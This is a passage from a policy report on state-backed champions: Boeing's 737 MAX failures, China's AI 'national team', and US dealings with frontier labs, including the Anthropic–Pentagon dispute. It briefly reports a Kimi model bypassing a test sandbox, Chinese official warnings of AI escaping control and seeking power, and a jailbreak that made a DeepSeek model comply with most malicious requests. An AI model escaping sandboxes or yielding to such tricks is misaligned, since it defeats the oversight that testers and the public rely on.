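On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push a Lion Air 737 MAX into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a correction the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Most other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

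### What Congress found

The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published its investigation in September 2020. It reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of responding employees who did safety checks for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, asked for production to stop because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued.

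Most of this evidence about safety culture dates from before the first crash. The findings on capture are more mixed. Congress had repeatedly told the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed three weeks before the Lion Air crash, so delegation itself did not depart from the statute. But the committee also found that, after Boeing objected, FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another aircraft. These decisions come closer to Carpenter's definition of capture.

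In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the employees Boeing chose to carry out checks on the agency's behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $244 million of it a criminal fine. A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the pilots and the only person the department prosecuted.

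Two days before the agreement's three-year term ended in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because of how the independent monitor would be chosen. The department then offered terms that required neither a guilty plea nor an independent monitor. Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request. He doubted that this served the public interest but, like Pitts in the HPE case, believed he had no power to refuse. Some of the families appealed.

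A conviction could have barred Boeing from government contracts unless the Pentagon granted an exception. In March 2025, while the charge was pending, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47. That choice would have made a ban on Boeing very inconvenient, though no public evidence shows that it influenced the prosecutors.

### Protection or cost pressure

Ordinary cost pressure explains the design of the 737 MAX well. Boeing feared losing customers to Airbus, and nearly every bad decision about MCAS saved time or avoided training costs. Airbus, also a champion, had years of support from European governments but no comparable disaster with the A320neo.

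Boeing's history also makes it hard to blame its decline on its status as a national champion. The Pentagon already depended on Boeing in the early 1990s, when its engineers developed the 777, which carried passengers for 18 years before any of them died in a crash. Many former employees date the decline to the 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, whose executives took senior positions and gave more weight to financial returns. Boeing spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019, but many companies without government favour did the same.

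Protection seems to have mattered more after the crashes. Most airlines that wanted to leave Boeing waited, because the only alternative was Airbus, which had years of orders to fill. When the pandemic cut off Boeing's income in 2020, Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for companies critical to national security, mainly with Boeing in mind. Boeing never took the money, because it borrowed $25 billion from private investors, who may have judged that the government would not let it fail.

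## China's designated AI companies since 2017

China named its AI champions publicly, whereas the American government never formally named Boeing or SpaceX a champion. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to lead one field each, according to the South China Morning Post's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*. They were the search company Baidu, the online retailer Alibaba, the games and messaging company Tencent, and iFlytek, which makes speech recognition software. The ministry added SenseTime, a facial recognition company, in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019, including the telecoms manufacturer Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision.

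DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019) lists the public resources that officials opened to the first five designated companies. The shareholdings in the table come from Cheng and Lim's *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (2025).

| Company | Field | Public resource | State shareholding, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving vehicles | Space for road tests | None |
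| Alibaba | Smart cities | City infrastructure | None |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data | None |
| iFlytek | Speech | The court system | 13.25% |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems | None |

In return, each company had to do research in its field and build an "open innovation platform", through which smaller firms could use its data, software and computing power. It also had to help start-ups and report to the ministry each year. The companies wrote many of the technical standards for their fields with officials, and large firms still help write them. People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) counts 29 general standards, which the market regulator developed with leading companies and research institutes, and 49 for particular industries.

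The designated companies received modest protection. None received a monopoly, and many competed in each other's fields. The industry ministry planned to support up to three firms in each of 17 areas, according to South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*. Local governments offered subsidies and tax breaks to AI companies in general. DigiChina thought the companies would probably have built their platforms anyway.

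Even access to public data may have been less useful than it seemed. Cheng and Lim found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what companies may do with government data, so companies often use synthetic, public or proprietary data instead. This is compatible with DigiChina's account, because a company can analyse scans for a hospital without being allowed to train its other products on them.

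Working for the state also exposed companies to foreign trade restrictions. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to five of the designated companies, Hikvision, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, over the surveillance and repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 places a vaguer obligation on every Chinese organisation and citizen, whether or not the ministry has chosen them. They must assist intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and keep what they learn about it secret. Some lawyers read this phrase as a limit on what agencies can demand. But a company trying to enforce that limit would need a court willing to rule against the security services, and it could not tell the public about the request.

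### Control with few shares

The state owned an average of 6.17 percent of each of the 15 champions at the end of 2024, according to Cheng and Lim's figures. Nearly half of that average comes from Hikvision, in which the state held 41.6 percent. The state had no shares in ten of the others.

Where the state does invest, it often gets a say in strategy without running the business. A subsidiary of the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile can nominate a director of iFlytek and at least one member of the board's strategy committee, but it promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

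A golden share is a small shareholding that carries a veto or other special rights. The Communist Party proposed golden shares for state media companies in 2013 and later extended them to private technology firms. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has bought stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Cheng and Lim write that such stakes are often about 1 percent and carry a veto over matters such as investment plans and senior appointments. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance says this does not affect its business outside China.

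Britain bought more than half of Anglo-Persian to get two directors with a veto. A golden share gives a state similar powers very cheaply. It also gives the state little stake in the company's profits, which avoids the conflict of interest that made British ministers reluctant to challenge Anglo-Persian.

The Party can also influence companies through internal Party committees. Company law requires firms to accommodate Party organisations, and most large technology companies have a committee. In a private company the committee usually has no formal vote on business decisions, but managers may sit on it, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision reflects the Party's influence or the managers' own judgment. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and the retailer JD.com have also held seats in national political bodies, where company leaders and officials can tell each other what they want.

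Registration gives the state a more direct hold over products. Since March 2022 companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023 they have also needed a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service with that potential. Technical rules from February 2024 explain how to test a chatbot:

- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. It tries at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
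- The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it should answer.

These tests are specific enough for an inspector to repeat, but they only check what a chatbot says. They would not show whether a model can break into a computer network or evade the people supervising it.

Cheng and Lim conclude that China's approach is collaborative and not necessarily autocratic. Their evidence is mostly company documents, contracts and published rules, which record inducements better than threats, and they acknowledge that they cannot see every channel of state influence. Historians have similar difficulty judging how freely IG Farben acted.

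### The campaign of 2020–22

On 24 October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the authorities halted a planned share offering of more than $34 billion by Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. That summer the same authority blocked a merger of two game-streaming companies that Tencent had backed, and ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music rights.

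TAL Education, which the ministry had chosen for "smart education" in 2019, suffered the worst setback of any designated company. In July 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, which was TAL's main business. TAL's shares lost about 70 percent of their value in a day.

Some of these measures had good grounds. Exclusive dealing by a dominant platform can harm merchants and customers, and competition authorities elsewhere also act against it. But the timing of the Ant decision made it look like punishment for Ma's speech. By October 2022 Alibaba's shares had lost about four fifths of their value, although a slowing economy and the threat of delisting in the United States also contributed.

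The campaign shows that the Chinese state can withdraw its favour from a champion, which Washington found very hard to do with Boeing. But the companies had little chance of winning an appeal, and managers could not be sure what the state would penalise next. That probably makes a company quicker to obey and less willing to tell officials they are wrong.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that most surprised the world, came from a company outside the national team. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with backing from the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's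 o1 on many tests, and let anyone download it. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, which Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023, was not on the national team either.

Alibaba, one of the original four, did succeed in the same field. Developers have downloaded its Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 other models from them, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also cites research by MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face on downloads, which measure popularity with developers rather than ability. That research put Chinese open models at 17.1 percent of global downloads over a year, compared with 15.8 percent for American ones.

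Of five prominent Chinese makers of open models (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax), only Alibaba was on the ministry's list. Officials evidently failed to predict the leading language model companies, but they were choosing leaders for speech, vision and vehicles, years before chatbots became a large business. Baidu now runs one of the world's largest robotaxi services, so it looks like a reasonable choice for its assigned field, although nobody can tell how well it would have done without the designation.

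The newcomers also had ties to the champions. Alibaba and Tencent invested in Moonshot, and Tencent became one of DeepSeek's largest backers. DeepSeek also drew on Chinese universities and an open-source community that the state and the champions had encouraged. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence against public support for AI.

China's experience is evidence against giving a national champion exclusive rights. If China had given Baidu a legal monopoly on language models in 2017, like the East India Company's monopoly on English trade with Asia, DeepSeek would have been illegal. Picking the wrong companies did less harm because China had left the market open to others.

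### Drawing the newcomers in

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang, on the day the company released R1, and one with President Xi Jinping a month later. Most of the state's money came after these meetings. State investors provided about 2 percent of DeepSeek's first outside funding round and 27 percent of its second, according to ifeng's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

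DeepSeek's second round raised 105.5 billion yuan, of which the state contributed about 28.5 billion, or 27 percent. China's national AI fund put in 1 billion, while institutions such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life invested between 2 and 8 billion each. In July 2026 China Money Network reported a possible valuation above 480 billion yuan. At that valuation, the state's 28.5 billion would buy at most about 6 percent of the company.

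*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) classifies China's approach as state-corporate fusion, where the state acts through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. A stake of this size is well short of fusion, but a company that needs billions for chips has a strong reason to keep state investors happy.

The state has also made it harder for people and companies to leave. Since early 2026 leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In September officials began requiring the spouses and children of some executives to get approval for foreign travel too. The same month China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security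 (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Beijing also made the American company Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins.

Moonshot's relationship with the state is less visible. InternetUA mentions a report that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

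The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has little need to seize its labs because it can steer them through licences, procurement, computing power and Party channels. According to the essay, Beijing would probably take harsher measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, or after a serious accident or a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, the essay argues, officials would first demand access and tighten licensing, since a takeover could drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable.

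According to the Cairo Review, there is also no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but did not publish proof. Chinese military tenders have mentioned DeepSeek's models, but this does not establish the company's involvement, because anyone, including the army, can download the models.

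### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have publicly treated losing control of AI as a serious danger since at least 2024. In a September 2024 safety framework, the Cyberspace Administration of China said it could not rule out AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. Xi said in July that AI should always remain under human control.

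China still has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. To limit the burden, the government would allow transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under looser rules. How useful the disclosures are will depend on whether the public can see them or only officials can.

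Later that month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually blunt warning in an essay on governing AI internationally. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also warned that during an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability, AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

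The essay calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but most of its proposals concern cooperation between countries. It suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and criticises export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. These positions serve China's diplomatic interests, but the warning about human extinction may still be sincere, because a Party journal had little need to include it to criticise export controls.

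### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can examine many Chinese models unusually well because the companies publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models and look for faults without the developer's permission. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AsiaOne. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The center has an interest in American success, but other laboratories can repeat the test on the same DeepSeek weights.

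Open weights also carry a risk, because users can remove a model's safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 on matters such as testing and safety teams. Tests of a released model reveal little about the company that made it, so an outsider would need internal records of how managers responded to faults and warnings to judge whether the companies kept these commitments. Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments, but according to AsiaOne, Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

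No outside body has published an investigation of DeepSeek or Moonshot like the one GAO did at the Navy's Knolls laboratory, where auditors invited staff to report problems. An employee of either company who wanted to warn the public would also have to consider China's secrecy laws and the need for permission to travel. Silence from these companies' staff is therefore very weak evidence that they have nothing to report.

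## What the United States and its AI labs have offered each other, 2023 to December 2026

The United States has dealt with the frontier labs through separate promises, contracts, proposals and lawsuits, which nobody has combined into one bargain. Unlike China, it has never published a list of AI champions. The table shows how far each of these dealings had got by early December 2026.

| Piece | What the state would give | What the labs would give | Status |
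|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Expertise on weapons and security | Access to new models, sometimes before release | In force, voluntary |
| Defence contracts | Payment and security clearances | Models for military and intelligence work | In force, but cancelled for Anthropic |
| "Grand bargain" | Electricity, visas and protection from spies | Help in adopting AI for national security | Proposed in a 2025 essay |
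| Loan guarantee | Cheaper borrowing for data centres | Nothing specified | Floated and refused in 2025 |
| State shareholding | Nothing specified | Shares, 5 percent in OpenAI's case | Discussed in 2026, no known agreement |
| Unrestricted military use | Continued contracts | Models for every lawful purpose | Refused by Anthropic, in court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Relief from some state laws | Evaluation of models | Leaked in October 2026 |

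### Voluntary tests and defence contracts

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangers before release and let outside experts take part. The Commerce Department then founded an AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which later tested DeepSeek's models.

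According to *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins 2025), some labs let the center examine new models before release and in return receive advice from officials who know things about weapons that companies don't. For example, the center has worked with the Department of Energy and Anthropic to assess whether models have dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons.

A lab can still decline to submit its models for government review. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported in July that the government had increased its oversight of new models, but that companies submitted them voluntarily. The government could restrict a model, though it had no routine right to examine it first. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models because of concerns about their safeguards, and later lifted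 the controls.

The defence contracts impose firmer duties. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

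Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon had all four parts of a bargain in an ordinary commercial form. The Pentagon paid, Anthropic supplied models, and the agreement would end after two years. Pentagon staff and cloud companies tested each new model before anyone used it in operations, but they did not test how Anthropic was developing the next one.

The contract terms also bound the Pentagon to Anthropic's usage policy for the military, which forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so nobody outside the government could check whether the Pentagon kept to those limits. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing them.

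### The proposed grand bargain

Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, think that such partnerships are too few and propose a much wider exchange. Private money paid for the growth of American AI, they argue, but the labs now need things that only a government can supply or permit:

- Electricity: Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Companies would pay for it, and the government would speed up permits and grid connections.
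- Talent: a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. The government would make it easier for such people to come and stay.
- Counter-espionage: the government would share intelligence about foreign hackers, help vet foreign staff and advise on security. A thief who copied a model's weights would avoid the cost of training it.

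In return, the labs would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI by providing models and hands-on advice from their engineers. Labs that did national security work would have to meet strict security standards, as other defence contractors do.

Buchanan and Collins say much less about checking and ending the bargain. They want more rigorous but still voluntary tests of new models. They expect the terms to change often as the technology does, and tell everyone to prepare for "constant renegotiation and rebalancing". That expectation is realistic, but the East India Company's early history shows how costly renegotiation can be when the parties have not agreed when it may happen.

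Buchanan and Collins also want limits on the state, and they call protections against domestic surveillance and human rights abuses essential to earning the developers' trust. A memorandum Biden signed in October 2024 included such safeguards while telling agencies to use more AI for national security. Within months of Buchanan and Collins's essay, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in open conflict over a similar safeguard.

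Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic, which also produced the electricity estimate. Their history is rather generous too. They write that du Pont and other companies all profited from helping the Manhattan Project, although du Pont's profit at Hanford was one dollar. Their model for AI is nineteenth-century American railways, which private companies mostly planned and built while the government arranged permits and set safety rules, such as requiring air brakes. But Congress did not require air brakes until 1893, three decades after it began subsidising the transcontinental line.

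### A federal guarantee for data centres

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee to help finance the company's computing infrastructure. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recounts that, after criticism online, Friar said she had meant that the private sector and the government should each play their part in building industrial capacity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout.

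Suppose a lab borrows $10 billion for a data centre and lenders want 9 percent interest because the lab might fail. If the Treasury promised to repay them if the lab could not, they might accept 5 percent, saving the lab $400 million a year. Taxpayers would pay nothing if the lab prospered, but could lose up to $10 billion if it failed. They would get no share of the profits unless the government asked for one. The guarantee would also give officials a financial reason to keep the lab in business, much as the loan of 1773 gave ministers a stake in the East India Company's revenue.

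The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 and its amendments gave railway companies public land along their routes and 30-year loans at low interest. The government secured cheap rates for its own freight and passengers, but farmers in towns with only one line had no such protection. According to Brookings, a short journey to market could cost them twice as much per unit of weight as a longer one on a route with competing railways. In 1887, Congress created a regulator to stop such discrimination. Brookings concludes that any publicly financed AI infrastructure should be open to all users on fair terms from the start.

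That condition would suit data centres that rent out computing power. It is harder to apply to a data centre that a lab builds to train its own models, because the lab has no spare capacity to share and its customers buy the finished model.

### From Intel to OpenAI

The government began buying shares in technology companies in August 2025, starting with the chipmaker Intel. It acquired 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion in total, which gave it 9.9 percent of the company and made it the largest shareholder. Much of the money came from grants it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, as Klaassen (2026) explains in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

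The government's stake in Intel is passive. According to Fortune (2026), the government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It received about two thirds of the shares when the deal closed, and the rest are in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. The American government acquired a large financial interest in Intel without learning more about what the company was doing, whereas Britain's Anglo-Persian shares came with two directors and a veto.

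Other purchases followed quickly. By July 2026 researchers had counted 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Several departments had made them, and no single office was in charge. By November the government had stakes in 40 companies, in industries such as chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Klaassen criticizes the government for having no strategy for selling these stakes.

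On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were considering stakes in AI developers too, and said that "pieces could be given to the American public". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that the White House had been discussing the idea with Altman for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares, and a public fund would pass some of the returns to households. In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI. Altman has suggested that other AI companies follow OpenAI's example.

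Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take a half share in each of the largest AI companies. Trump said he and Sanders were not that far apart on certain economic matters. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes government shareholdings, argues that Republicans who tolerated Trump's share purchases will struggle to object to Sanders's plan. It also notes that some congressional Republicans have tried to write equity stakes into law.

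There are no reports that Anthropic has made a similar offer. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake. As of early December, none of these talks was known to have led to an agreement with a frontier lab.

OpenAI's offer is an odd bargain because the company would give away something valuable and nobody has said what it would get in return. Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. The hosts of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast mention other possible motives, including goodwill from Trump and government contracts. No published evidence shows which motive matters most.

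The direct benefit to households would be small. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $375 for each of some 133 million American households. If a fund paid out 3 percent of that a year, each household would get about $11. But $50 billion would be a substantial interest for officials deciding how strictly to regulate OpenAI.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

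In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating over GenAI.mil, a platform that would make Claude more widely available to the military. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address.

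The Pentagon did not want suppliers to have a say in lawful military operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over some of its lawful uses.

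Michael said two episodes had increased his concern. One was a meeting in December 2025 in which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The company may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during an operation.

The other episode followed the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a contractor, about Claude's role. Michael wrote that this created doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

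### How the Pentagon responded

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon or the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law under which oil companies had coordinated their shipments in the 1950s, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

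The two threats imply opposite views of Claude, as too risky to keep and as too important to lose. They were still compatible as bargaining tactics, because either would have seriously harmed Anthropic if carried out.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

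Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written a day earlier. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

Anthropic told the courts that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, so the greater danger was losing private customers.

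The government meanwhile remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei visited the White House to discuss working together on it. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One law, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person," including one who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use.

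On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that the sweeping measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless".

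Much of the ruling depended on what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery. Michael had warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

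In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law's definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic shaped what Claude would and would not do, even if its intentions were noble. The majority accepted that the company had no remote switch, but noted that it trains every new version and that the Pentagon cannot rely on old models forever.

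The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI. It held that any failure to give notice was harmless, because Anthropic later had an opportunity to respond and Hegseth still refused to change the decision.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of neighboring verbs such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covered deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not Anthropic's open enforcement of its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is not neutral, since it supported Anthropic in court, but its members are the kind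 of companies that would be affected by the ruling.

The two rulings are compatible on what counts as a risk, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They conflict over why the government acted. Michael's memo partly supports both accounts. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its limits, and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The refused clause can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, which looks much more like punishment.

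The appeals court's point about new versions is sound, but it applies to every lab, because any customer that needs the next model depends on the company that trains it. The Pentagon could limit this dependence by keeping several suppliers and testing each new model, and it was already doing both.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force in the meantime.

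### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had also been trying to get Congress to write the rules. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence. The government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

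Safety advocates called this weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. If evaluators need no licence, the quality of an evaluation depends heavily on who chooses the evaluator. The court test could also be hard to meet. If an evaluation showed that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, but nobody was known to be planning an attack, a judge might not consider the harm imminent, even though it could be catastrophic.

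There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because it would stop officials from blocking a model merely to punish its developer. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about that in October 2026. A court applying a less demanding test could still prevent such punishment.

Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would revise it. The wording matters because the override of state laws is the bill's main protection for the labs. If the override cancelled state safety laws before federal rules of similar strength took effect, the labs would gain from the bill even if the new checks turned out to be weak.

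### Which parts are missing

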